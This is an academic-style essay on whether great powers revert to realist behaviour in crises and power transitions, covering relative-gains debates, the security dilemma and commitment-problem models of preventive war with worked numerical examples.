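# Do great powers return to realist behaviour in crises and power transitions?

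## What would count as a return to realist behaviour

Great powers are states strong enough to shape the security of the whole international system. In *War and International Politics*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2025) counts China, Russia and the United States as today's three great powers. No higher authority can enforce agreements between them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy in this sense does not mean disorder, since states still trade, sign treaties and exchange ambassadors. But if one state breaks a treaty or sends in its army, the victim has no police to call.

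Realism is a family of theories which hold that anarchy makes states rely on their own power and distrust lasting cooperation. Institutionalism holds that rules and organisations help self-interested states cooperate by supplying information and making cheating less worthwhile. Much of the disagreement between the two concerns crises and power transitions. A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised chance of war. In a power transition, a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one. Many people believe that great powers drop their cooperative habits at such moments and return to self-help, each relying on its own means to survive. Testing this belief requires specifying beforehand what behaviour would count as a return.

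### What realists and institutionalists expect

Realists often begin with Thucydides, the Greek historian who explained the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC) by the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* recounts, twentieth-century realists such as Hans Morgenthau attributed the struggle for power to human nature. Kenneth Waltz instead attributed it to the structure of the international system. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, he treated states much as economists treat firms. Each wants above all to survive, and a shared environment pushes them towards similar conduct, whatever their governments or ideologies. Cooperation is limited because a state cannot be sure what its partners intend and may fear that a deal will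 benefit them more than itself, which is the problem of relative gains.

Structural realists disagree about how much power states want. *The Best Defense*, The National Interest's review of Mearsheimer's main book, describes this as a disagreement over whether states "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for settling for enough. Defensive realists such as Waltz think states do, and predict that a great power will arm and look for allies until it feels secure, and then mostly try to keep what it has.

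Offensive realists predict that a great power will seek advantage until it dominates its own region, and will try to stop rivals from dominating theirs. Their central text is Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), whose thesis, in the words of Publishers Weekly's review, is that each state pursues survival "by maximizing its share of world power". In a lecture in Athens, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) derives this thesis from five assumptions: states live under anarchy, all of them have some capacity to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, survival is the first goal of each, and they calculate rationally. Under these assumptions, a neighbour that grows strong can do harm and may one day want to, and nobody will step in if it does. A government that puts survival first will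 plan for that case, and its best protection is to be far stronger than anyone nearby.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that states cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Mearsheimer, who once worked in American air force intelligence, recalls that analysts could count Soviet missiles and armoured divisions but never agreed on what Soviet leaders wanted. Even if analysts judge a government's aims correctly today, they learn little about what its successors will want in ten years.

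In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, the institutionalists Keohane and Martin (1995) accept that states are rational egoists and that no higher authority can enforce their agreements. But they argue that states plan for the worst because they lack information, and that institutions can provide good information, which should make such planning less necessary. An institution here is any lasting set of agreed rules between states, with or without an organisation to run it, so the term covers a two-page treaty as well as the United Nations. They add that institutions make bargaining easier and promises more credible, and give states an obvious arrangement to settle on when several would work.

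The central text of institutionalism is an earlier book about the world economy, Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Harmony exists when each state's selfish policy happens to suit the others. States cooperate when their policies clash and they adjust them. Cooperation therefore requires some conflict, so conflict between two states is not evidence that they are failing to cooperate. Keohane predicts that states with substantial common interests can build institutions, and that these can outlast the dominance of the power that founded them because rules are easier to keep than to create.

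Since both camps start from selfish states under anarchy, a finding that a government acted out of self-interest cannot decide between them.

### Three claims about pressure

Some realists claim that great powers always behave as realism predicts. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers are always in a position where steps one takes for its own safety make others less safe, which almost always leads them to compete. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, applies a similar view to the past 226 years. A summary of the article in the magazine India's World quotes its claim that states under anarchy "have no choice but to compete". If that is right, great powers cannot return to realist behaviour, because they never stopped behaving that way. "Always" is somewhat too strong, though, since Mearsheimer says in his Athens lecture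 that no theory is right all the time, and that his own book on the Israel lobby contradicts his theory, which leaves out domestic politics.

The narrower reversion claim allows that law, commerce or domestic politics may govern a great power's conduct in quiet years, but holds that these influences give way when a crisis breaks out or power shifts. Evidence for it must therefore show a period of less realist conduct followed by a measurable move towards more realist conduct. Some realists already include domestic politics in their theory. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman, in *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, ask when domestic factors keep states from the strategies that balance-of-power theory predicts. Under the reversion claim, this happens when the danger is remote. The part of the claim about shifting power comes from Thucydides, and later theorists have added a mechanism,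 which is that a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to artificial intelligence, where a race could leave governments unsure of the balance of power and afraid that a rival will overtake them.

The opposite claim is that cooperation often survives pressure and sometimes grows under it. Keohane argues that an institution can survive in conditions too harsh for anyone to have founded it. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman gives an example of growth. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty giving up their intermediate-range missiles. That September, American officials had argued in front of President Reagan over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two governments signed in December, and Vaynman thinks the doubts probably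 helped. A state that is sure its enemy will cheat signs nothing, but when it becomes less sure, a closely monitored deal is worth the risk. By contrast, states that used to trust each other informally respond to new doubts by putting their understandings in writing. The uncertainty in Vaynman's account comes from political upheaval inside the rival state, so it bears only indirectly on military crises.

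*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on AI governance, goes further and asserts that major change in global institutions requires crisis. Even if that is true, many crises could still pass without producing such change.

### A baseline and five signs

Testing whether states have reverted to realist behaviour requires comparing how they treated each other on the same issues before and after the shock. Perfect cooperation is not a useful baseline, because every pair of great powers falls short of it. The comparison should cover trends as well as levels. If a state's military budget grew by 4 per cent a year both before and after a crisis, the state is arming but has not reverted, whereas a jump to 12 per cent a year would suggest reversion. Crises have dates, so the baseline period is fairly easy to set. Power transitions take decades, so the researcher has to pick a starting year from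 before the gap in power began to close, and should check that other reasonable starting years give a similar result.

Five kinds of conduct are open enough to observation to serve as signs, and each has an opposite that would count against reversion.

| Conduct | Move towards realism | Move the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | The state refuses an agreement that would benefit both sides, because of what the rival would gain | It accepts such an agreement even though the rival gains more |
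| Arms and technology | It arms faster, or denies the rival technology that it used to sell | It slows its arming, or reopens sales |
| Preventive action | It uses force or sabotage to stop the rival from becoming stronger later | It lets the rival grow and negotiates the terms |
| Institutions | It leaves shared institutions, or stays and ignores their rules | It obeys rules that have become costly, or helps to write new ones |
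| Concealment | It hides forces or programmes that it used to disclose | It discloses more, or admits inspectors |

None of these is proof by itself. A government may refuse a good deal because it expects cheating or wants a different good deal; Keohane and Martin stress that states often agree that they need to cooperate but quarrel over the form. A refusal indicates zero-sum conduct (treating any gain for the rival as an equal loss for oneself) only if the rival's gain is the reason for it. Secrecy is ambiguous too, because a state may want an agreement and still hide things from inspectors, who could find its weaknesses while verifying compliance. Vaynman quotes the American secretary of state George Shultz weighing that risk in 1988, while preparing for another treaty with Moscow.

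The signs can also conflict. Kenneth Waltz gives an example from July 1990 in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). NATO, the American-led military alliance, had announced that it would draw up new force plans, but by the end of the month its main European members had declared large cuts without waiting for the plans. They bypassed their institution, as a realist would expect, but they did so to disarm. A single score for "realism" would hide this conflict, so the five signs need separate entries.

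### Why the test is hard

NATO also shows how a theory can survive a failed forecast. In 1990 Mearsheimer wrote that without the Soviet threat the United States was likely to abandon the European continent. Waltz expected the alliance to dwindle and eventually disappear. Instead it took in new members. Waltz replied that NATO had lost its old function and survived as a means of prolonging America's grip on European foreign and military policy, and he said his forecast was wrong because he had underestimated "America's folly". He may be right about the history. But if the alliance's end and its expansion both count as confirming realism, its fate cannot be used to test the theory. Keohane and Martin complain that realists start with universal statements and add exceptions once the facts are known.

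Institutionalists can also avoid refutation. Keohane and Martin claim that institutions "sometimes matter", and they add that finding a weak institution hardly refutes them, since they never said that all institutions were strong. Either camp can fix this by writing down its prediction, and the conditions under which it applies, before looking at the outcome. Waltz's remark that structures "shape and shove" states without determining what they do is sensible, but it predicts little until someone specifies how strong the effect is and how soon it should appear.

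Compliance is also hard to interpret, because states tend to join institutions whose rules they already meant to follow. A good record among members may therefore reflect who joined rather than the institution's influence, which researchers call a selection effect. Keohane and Martin concede that the ideal experiment, which would vary the institution and hold everything else constant, cannot be run.

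India's World reports Mearsheimer's count of nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly after that. Nine cases support very little. If a power shift had preceded six of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 30 to about 93 per cent, even assuming that the wars were independent, which the two world wars plainly were not. A list of wars also omits the power shifts that ended peacefully, so it cannot show whether shifts make war more likely. The record of cooperation is longer. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her list includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, which provide little evidence of whether rivals restrain themselves by choice.

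In an invented case, Arvia is the leading power and Belmar is catching up. In the same month, Arvia bans the sale of advanced machine tools to Belmar and opens a hotline between the two defence ministries. Both realists and institutionalists can explain this behaviour. A realist would say that Arvia is holding back a rival's growth and taking a small step to guard against an accidental war. An institutionalist would say that the two rivals compete over industry but have begun to write rules where their interests overlap.

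It would help to know the history of the two measures. If Arvia had already banned the tools for ten years and only the hotline is new, Arvia has moved towards cooperation since the baseline. If the ban is new and the hotline replaces regular talks that Arvia has just broken off, it has moved away from cooperation. It would also help to know what Arvia turned down. For example, Belmar might offer to let inspectors confirm that the tools stay in civilian factories. If Arvia refuses even though its own experts think the inspections would work, and its cabinet papers give Belmar's economic growth as the reason, the ban is zero-sum conduct.

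The hotline is harder to judge, because a realist can explain even its honest use by the fear of war. Suppose two warships collide and Arvia immediately tells Belmar where the rest of its fleet is, giving up a military advantage. A useful comparison would be a collision before the hotline existed, when Arvia was equally strong and equally afraid of war. If Arvia kept silent then but shared its fleet's position after the hotline was set up, fear of war alone does not explain the difference, and the institutionalist has evidence that the realist must explain.

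## When states care more about relative than absolute gains

Structural realists think a state may be right to turn down a profitable deal if its partner stands to profit more. A state's absolute gain is how much better off a deal makes it, and its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its partner. Waltz had raised the problem of relative gains, and the political scientist Joseph Grieco made it central to a case against institutionalism. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that institutionalists misunderstand why anarchy makes cooperation hard, because they worry about cheating and overlook that a deal can leave one side weaker even when everyone honours it.

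### How a good deal becomes a bad one

Under anarchy, a state's safety depends on its strength compared with others. Governments can turn the gains from a deal into military power, since money buys weapons and better engines can be used in tanks as well as tractors. A friendly partner may also turn hostile. Vaynman quotes the realist Charles Glaser: "the line between allies and adversaries is not always sharp". A state that gains less than its partner today may therefore face a stronger enemy later, and its own gains may not make up for that. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if its partners seem likely to gain more, even when its own gains are large.

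Grieco also put the idea into a formula. If V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's, the state values the deal at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Suppose a deal gives A 3 units and B 5, so that the gap is 2. If k is 0, A values the deal at 3 and signs. If k is 1, the deal is still worth 1. At 1.5 it is worth nothing, and above that A refuses, although signing would have made it richer.

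B could save the deal by giving A one unit, because a split of 4 and 4 has no gap and is worth 4 to each side at any k. So to explain a refusal, we also have to explain why the two states didn't even out the split. The gain may be know-how, which is hard to divide, or B may want to keep its lead. If k is very large for both states, they act as if the game were zero-sum, because their own gains count for almost nothing beside the gap, and any gap that pleases one displeases the other just as much.

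The premises suggest that k should be higher for trade in machine tools that can make missile parts than for trade in coffee, and higher when the partner is strong, near and hostile. The Open University's *China and the USA* attributes a moderate version of this view to many realists, who think relative gains matter more with a powerful and antagonistic rival and less where the threat is small. Grieco thought k stays above zero even between allies.

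Lieshout noticed that a state can accept a deal under Grieco's formula that it would refuse under Grieco's verbal rule. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gets 35 more. But with k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. A state starts to refuse when k reaches its own gain divided by the gap, which is about 0.71 here and 1.5 in the deal between A and B.

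These thresholds help test whether states revert to realist behaviour. Because nobody can observe k, anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by supposing that k was high. But a state that accepts Lieshout's deal has a k of at most 0.71, and a state that refuses the deal between A and B because of the gap has a k of at least 1.5. If a state accepted terms like Lieshout's before a crisis and refused terms like A's after it, with the same rival and over similar goods, its k at least doubled.

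Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignores what happens without the deal. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. In the formula, if k is 2, the deal is worth −1 to A, but A should still sign if having no deal is worth −4. Danger from a third party can thus make a realist state more cooperative.

Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, finds the distinction unhelpful. Following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, Miller argues that states fight over things they can divide, such as territory or market access, and that a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. Any later benefit is a dividend of the settlement. In 1993, for example, India and China reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed. India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill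 that followed did not change that. Miller is right about the land, but Grieco's question still applies, because a government deciding whether to sign has to weigh the dividend against the land and consider what its rival will do with its own dividend.

### When fighting is cheap

Grieco's k describes what states want. Miller, drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell, contrasts this with how economists treat firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both maximise profit, and they explain the firms' different behaviour by the markets they operate in. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explains the behaviour of states in the same way. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves, but they start to worry about relative gains when their circumstances allow one of them to use an advantage against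 the other. Whether circumstances allow this depends above all on the cost of fighting.

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. A and B each hold territory worth 20 units, and the winner of a war would take both territories. At first each has an even chance of winning, so war would bring B 20 units on average, minus the cost of fighting, and B stays at home. Then the two sign the deal that gives A 3 and B 5, and B spends its extra gain on arms, which raises its chance of winning to 60 per cent. War now brings B 24 units on average, minus the cost. If fighting costs each side 10 units, B still has no reason to attack, and A keeps its 3 units. If it costs 1, B attacks, and A loses 4 units of territory on average plus 1 in costs, for a deal that brought it 3. A should see this coming and refuse. Its wants are the same in both cases, and only the price of war differs. (The example leaves out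 the possibility that A buys B off.)

This improves on Grieco's version because it can explain why states worry about relative gains at some times and not at others. Anarchy cannot explain this because, as Miller points out, it is always present, whereas the losses from using force vary. A new weapon that let states conquer with few losses could cause two governments to return suddenly to realist behaviour even if their aims had not changed.

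Powell's result is weaker where a state can profit from an advantage without fighting. War between nuclear powers would be ruinous, so his model implies that they should care little about gaps in gains. But a state with a lead in some vital technology might extract concessions by threatening to cut off supplies, which would give its partner reason to care about the gap however destructive war would be. Governments would also have reason to care if they expected to be able to use force again without ruinous losses in ten years. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the matter in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

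### Two powers or many

Duncan Snidal, the third party to that debate, argued in 1991 that the relative-gains problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose A gains 3 from a deal with B, B gains 5, and A compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, A falls behind by 2. If there is also an outsider that gains nothing, the average drops to 2.5 and A is ahead by 0.5. With ten other states, nine of which gain nothing, A is ahead by 2.5. A state that stayed out of such deals would fall behind those that made them, so even a government that cares above all about its relative position should want to join in.

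This result depends on A caring about the outsiders, and in a contest between two great powers it may care very little. If B accounts for 90 per cent of A's worries and the states that gain nothing account for the other 10 per cent, the weighted average is 4.5 and the gap is 1.5. A then refuses once k exceeds 2, so the outsiders raise the threshold only from 1.5 to 2. The gap disappears when B's share of A's worries falls to 60 per cent. How far Snidal's argument applies to a pair such as the United States and China therefore depends on how much each fears the other compared with everyone else, which cannot be worked out from the number of states.

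Grieco complained that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, attacked two other assumptions. He argued that states compare percentage gains rather than units, and that the number of states usually grows because one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. If a state with 200 units of power splits into halves of 100, a gain of 5 units is 5 per cent for one of the halves but would have been 2.5 per cent for the old state. A state cooperating with that half may therefore worry more than before, even though there are now more states. Mosher concluded that relative gains can continue to obstruct cooperation under many conditions.

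Snidal's argument also depends on outsiders missing out on the benefits of cooperation. According to a research proposal listed on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, his conclusion fails for public goods among many states. The proposal rests on its applicant's own master's dissertation, but the point is plausible because a state that pays to clean the air gains no lead over neighbours who breathe the cleaner air for free.

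### Whether one state's safety must threaten another

Powell's argument leaves open what makes an advantage dangerous. Much of the answer comes from work on the security dilemma, in which one state's safety measures make others less safe. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. An essay from the IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies global conflict, credits him with anticipating the idea that wars come from uncertainty about intentions.

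Jervis began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection. In Miller's version, each player loses 1 if both hold back and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the player who holds back loses 10 and the defector loses nothing. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect, but only 3 if both always hold back.

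Repeating the game can help if the players do not know which round is the last. If they do know, nothing deters defection in that round or, by the same reasoning, in the rounds before it. Suppose each player would answer a defection by defecting for ever. Defecting then leaves a player 1 better off now but 4 worse off in every later round. If the chance of another round is always 20 per cent, a player can expect an average of a quarter of a round more, so the gain and the loss are equal. Any higher chance favours restraint. But Miller objects that international politics may not offer another round, since one side may be able to eliminate the other. A government that fears a disarming first strike has little reason to rely on future reciprocity.

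Jervis concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also more likely when mutual restraint brings large benefits and mutual defection does serious harm. Military technology and geography affect these gains and losses.

One feature is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose attackers need three times the defender's strength to win. Two states with 100 divisions each are then both safe, and either could add 50 without endangering the other. But if an attacker can win with only 80 per cent of the defender's strength, a state facing 100 divisions needs more than 125 to be safe, its neighbour then needs more than 156, and no pair of numbers makes both safe. The other feature is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive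 ones. Fortifications cannot invade a neighbour, while tanks can defend a border or cross it. Combining the two features gives Jervis's four possible worlds.

| | States can tell defensive from offensive forces | States cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | The safest world: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone | Arming causes alarm, but moderate forces can keep both sides safe |
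| Attack has the advantage | Aggressors give themselves away by what they buy, but peaceful states may need offensive weapons too | The most dangerous world: peaceful states arm just as aggressors do, and striking first pays |

The first variable also helps to explain Grieco's k. If attackers need a threefold advantage, a rival that gains 2 per cent more from a trade deal is no more able to invade than before, but the same 2 per cent could matter a great deal if a small lead wins wars. According to Miller, Powell made this point in 1994 when he argued that scholars had mistaken the concern for relative gains for a cause, when it is an effect of the security environment.

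However, both variables are hard to measure. In 1914 the European general staffs planned rapid offensives, but trenches and machine guns stopped most of them, so leaders may act on a mistaken view of which world they are in. Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive can also depend on the state's other weapons. A missile shield is defensive by itself, but a state that has one may feel freer to launch its own missiles. Rosato believes that great powers always face the security dilemma, which implies that they never live in the safest of the four worlds.

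### Cooperation as a form of self-help

Glaser used similar reasoning to argue that realists draw the wrong conclusion from their own theory. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), he accepted that states must look after themselves but denied that this means competing. Arming has risks too, since a state may lose the arms race or frighten a rival that only wanted to be safe. Restraint can sometimes protect a state better and show the rival that it is not greedy, and in those cases a state looking after itself should cooperate.

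Miller's numbers can illustrate why a government may be right to sign an arms treaty with a rival it distrusts. If A rejects the treaty, both sides arm and A loses 5. If A signs and complies, it loses 1 when B complies and 10 when B secretly cheats. Signing is better if the chance of cheating is below about 44 per cent. If inspectors could expose cheating early enough to reduce the loss from 10 to 6, A could accept a risk of up to 80 per cent.

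The weakness is that A would also do better by cheating, since it would face no penalty if undetected. B knows this and doubts A just as A doubts B. Miller complains that Glaser shows in the abstract that self-help could lead to cooperation, without saying how or through what institution. Inspection is an obvious candidate, but then Glaser's realism starts to look like institutionalism. Miller makes the reverse complaint about Keohane and Martin, since a realist could accept most of what they say institutions do.

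If Glaser is right, a treaty between rivals is not in itself evidence against realism, and an arms race does not always support it, because a state that races when restraint would have been safer is failing by realist standards. Anyone who claims that great powers return to realist behaviour after a shock therefore needs to specify what the shock changed. A crisis that reveals a rival's aggressive aims should reduce cooperation, but one that reveals how destructive a war would be could increase it.

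### How people reason about rivals

These models all assume that governments weigh gains and risks coolly. Realists often call such conduct realpolitik, which a speaker at the University of Birmingham (2016) defined as pursuing egoistic interests under structural constraints. By that definition it is a kind of rationality, in which a leader picks efficient means to chosen ends and allows for obstacles. In *The Rarity of Realpolitik*, the political scientist Brian Rathbun (2018) argues that it takes a detachment few leaders have. His main case is Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who united Germany in 1871, whom he treats as an exception. The Cato Institute's summary of an interview with Rathbun draws the lesson that diplomats should allow for their own biases as well as those of other states.

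A study of Bismarck can show what realpolitik requires of a person, but not how rare it is. Measuring that would require coding the reasoning of many leaders, chosen without regard to their reputations. Rathbun's argument also does not imply that leaders who do not practise realpolitik are gentler. An angry or humiliated leader may refuse a good deal without considering the balance of power. The refusal would look like realist behaviour from outside, but the realist explanation would be wrong.

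Experiments can separate such motives better than diplomatic history can, though they mostly study ordinary citizens. *Folk Realism* (Kertzer and McGraw, 2012) measured how strongly members of the public held realist beliefs, then varied how much people knew about a foreign conflict in a laboratory experiment. If the structural realists are right about human reasoning, uncertainty should push everyone towards realist views. Instead, the response depended on whether people already leaned that way, and fear played a larger part than many realists assume. This supports a limited version of the reversion claim, in which people become more realist in the face of danger if they are already disposed to realism. However, the experiment measured support for realist policies, and a person may support a strong defence without believing that every gain for the rival is a loss.

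Realist opinions do not necessarily come from a clearer view of the world either. At the University of Kansas, Danielle Snider measured participants' blind and constructive patriotism and gave them a true-or-false quiz on past American interventions abroad. Some items were critical of the United States and others flattering. The results fitted what Snider calls a "realism as ignorance" hypothesis, but a correlation cannot show that ignorance makes people realists, and the quiz covered only a small part of what a strategist needs to know.

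Unlike these participants, leaders have experience, advisers and secret intelligence, and their mistakes can kill people. An experiment on citizens can show that fear can change how people judge a rival, but not how often this happens among leaders. However, Kertzer later pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Public opinion also matters directly where leaders need votes. A president who would otherwise accept a deal that gives their country 3 units and the rival 5 may reject it because an election opponent will campaign on the rival's larger gain.

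## Why a shift in power can make promises worthless

In the earlier example of a trade deal that paid for arms, B attacked A once B had little to lose by fighting, and A had no chance to buy B off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why threatened states do not always buy their rivals off. War destroys lives and property, so the two sides have less to share afterwards. Governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar settlement in advance and avoid those losses.

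Suppose Arvia and its rising rival Belmar quarrel over a province that yields 1 unit of revenue in every period. Both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war would cost each side 1 and give the winner the province for good. If Arvia would win with probability 0.7, war is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to Arvia and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to Belmar. War would use up 2 of the 10, so both sides would do better with any division that gives Arvia more than 6 and less than 8.

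Fearon found only two convincing reasons why rational states might miss such a deal. One is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia that its army was good just by saying so, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength.

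Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that scholars had relied too much on private information to explain war. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted, whereas states should become less likely to fight as they learn about each other if ignorance is the whole problem. Powell also reclassified as a commitment problem a third explanation, which Fearon had thought possible but weak, that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. The rivals could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds as a war but without the death and destruction, if each could trust the other to accept losing.

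### How future strength spoils a present deal

Now suppose that Arvia's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.4 in the next period and stay there. Belmar would probably lose a war now, so it tries to buy Arvia off. It can hand over all of this period's revenue, which is 1, and promise a generous share later. But from the next period on, Belmar could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it would not keep a promise that left it with less. Arvia can therefore count on at most the other 5, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to it. War now is worth 6, so Arvia attacks.

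Both states would have preferred a deal that gave Arvia 0.65 of the revenue forever, because Arvia would get 6.5 instead of 6 and Belmar 3.5 instead of 2. Belmar could sign this deal sincerely. But one period later, it would get 3.5 by keeping its word and 5 by fighting, and Arvia can work this out in advance.

If Arvia's chance will fall only to 0.5, Belmar can later get 4 by fighting, which leaves up to 6 for Arvia. Arvia can then get up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 from peace, so a deal exists. Powell's general rule compares the shift with the amount that peace saves. In the first case, Belmar's value from fighting rises from 2 today to 5 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 5 is worth 4.5 today, so the shift is 2.5, while peace saves only 2. In the second case, the shift is 1.6, which is less than peace saves.

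The risk of war depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size. Suppose Arvia's chance still falls to 0.4, but by 0.1 a period. Belmar can let Arvia keep all the revenue for three periods and half of it after that, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 5, or about 6.36. Arvia accepts, although it ends up just as weak as in the case that led to war. People who use these models therefore worry about sudden changes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to a race for superintelligent AI.

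These figures assume that Belmar gives Arvia as much as it can credibly promise. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its rival barely enough to prevent a war. After a fall to 0.5, Arvia would then get only 4, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and Arvia would attack after all. With these numbers, war follows under both assumptions if the fall ends below about 0.46, and under neither if it ends above about 0.66. Between the two, the outcome depends on which state has more bargaining power later.

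Each state in the example knows exactly what the other wants, and neither would fight if it could get the same result peacefully. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. He reads the Gulf War of 1991 this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it could have driven hard bargains if it had controlled much of the world's oil.

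These two states want the same province, but *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its interests conflict with those of the rising one. The declining state can adopt limited containment, which gives a rival with hostile aims less reason to fake friendliness, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In this model, preventive war (war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later) is rational only if the declining state knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own. Large power shifts still produce some competition between states whose goals are compatible. This suggests that a power shift could bring a measurable return to realist behaviour without war.

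Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. The first is when striking first brings a large advantage. A state that keeps negotiating then gives its rival the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The second is when the disputed prize is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked. Fearon later showed that such disputes need not end in war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, because the stronger side can then take a little at a time without ever making resistance worthwhile. The danger comes from places such as a mountain pass, where ceding a little territory changes the balance a lot.

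### When the argument applies

Arvia attacks only because it sees the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses, rather than economic growth. If Arvia can observe Belmar's weapons programme, its threat to attack as soon as the programme starts gives Belmar no reason to start it, and peace holds. If the programme is hard to observe, Belmar may hope to finish it before Arvia finds out, and Arvia may attack on suspicion alone.

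Suspicion alone can be enough to make a state attack. Suppose that in peacetime each state's share of the revenue matches its chance of winning a war. If Belmar is building nothing, Arvia keeps 0.7 a period, so peace is worth 7 to it. If Belmar is secretly building a weapon that will cut Arvia's chance to 0.4, peace is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3. War is worth 6 either way. Arvia does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 37 per cent, so it may well attack a state that is building nothing. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was partly a response to suspected weapons programmes, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. If states can arm in secret, a rising state is more tempted to do so, and a state that isn't arming will find that hard to prove.

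Belmar might also avoid war by limiting its own growth. In the model in Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011), shifts in power never lead to war if states can negotiate over the sources of their power. A rising state can give up a weapons programme or agree to a demilitarised zone, and arms control is an attempt to avoid war in this way. Fearon gives an older example: European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Chadefaux concludes that if war does occur, such negotiations must have been impossible or not worthwhile. Third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of converting one source of power into another can all make them not worthwhile. A government can scrap missiles, but it can hardly promise to stop its economy from growing.

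A real attack may only postpone the shift in power, whereas war in the example settles the matter for good. Suppose a raid costs Arvia 1 and delays the fall in its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4 by four periods. If shares again match the chances of winning, Arvia keeps an extra 0.3 in each of those periods. That is worth 0.93 today, so the raid is not worthwhile. A five-period delay is worth 1.11, slightly more than the raid costs. The raid would be worth less if it made Belmar more determined to arm.

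Greater losses from war make a deal easier to reach in two ways. They make attacking now less attractive to Arvia, and they reduce what Belmar could gain by fighting later, which makes Belmar's promises more believable. If each side's losses from war were 1.3 instead of 1, attacking would be worth 5.7 to Arvia and peace could be worth about 5.77, so a deal would be possible even with the fall to 0.4.

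Powell gives a simple version of this for very patient states. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the fall in the declining state's chance of winning must exceed *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a war. When war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. When it destroys three tenths, the fall must exceed about 43 points, and when it destroys half, no fall can be large enough. A nuclear exchange would destroy far more than half of almost anything worth fighting over. Two states that can each retaliate with nuclear weapons should therefore not deliberately start a preventive war, although sabotage or a ban on technology sales might still do little enough damage to be worthwhile.

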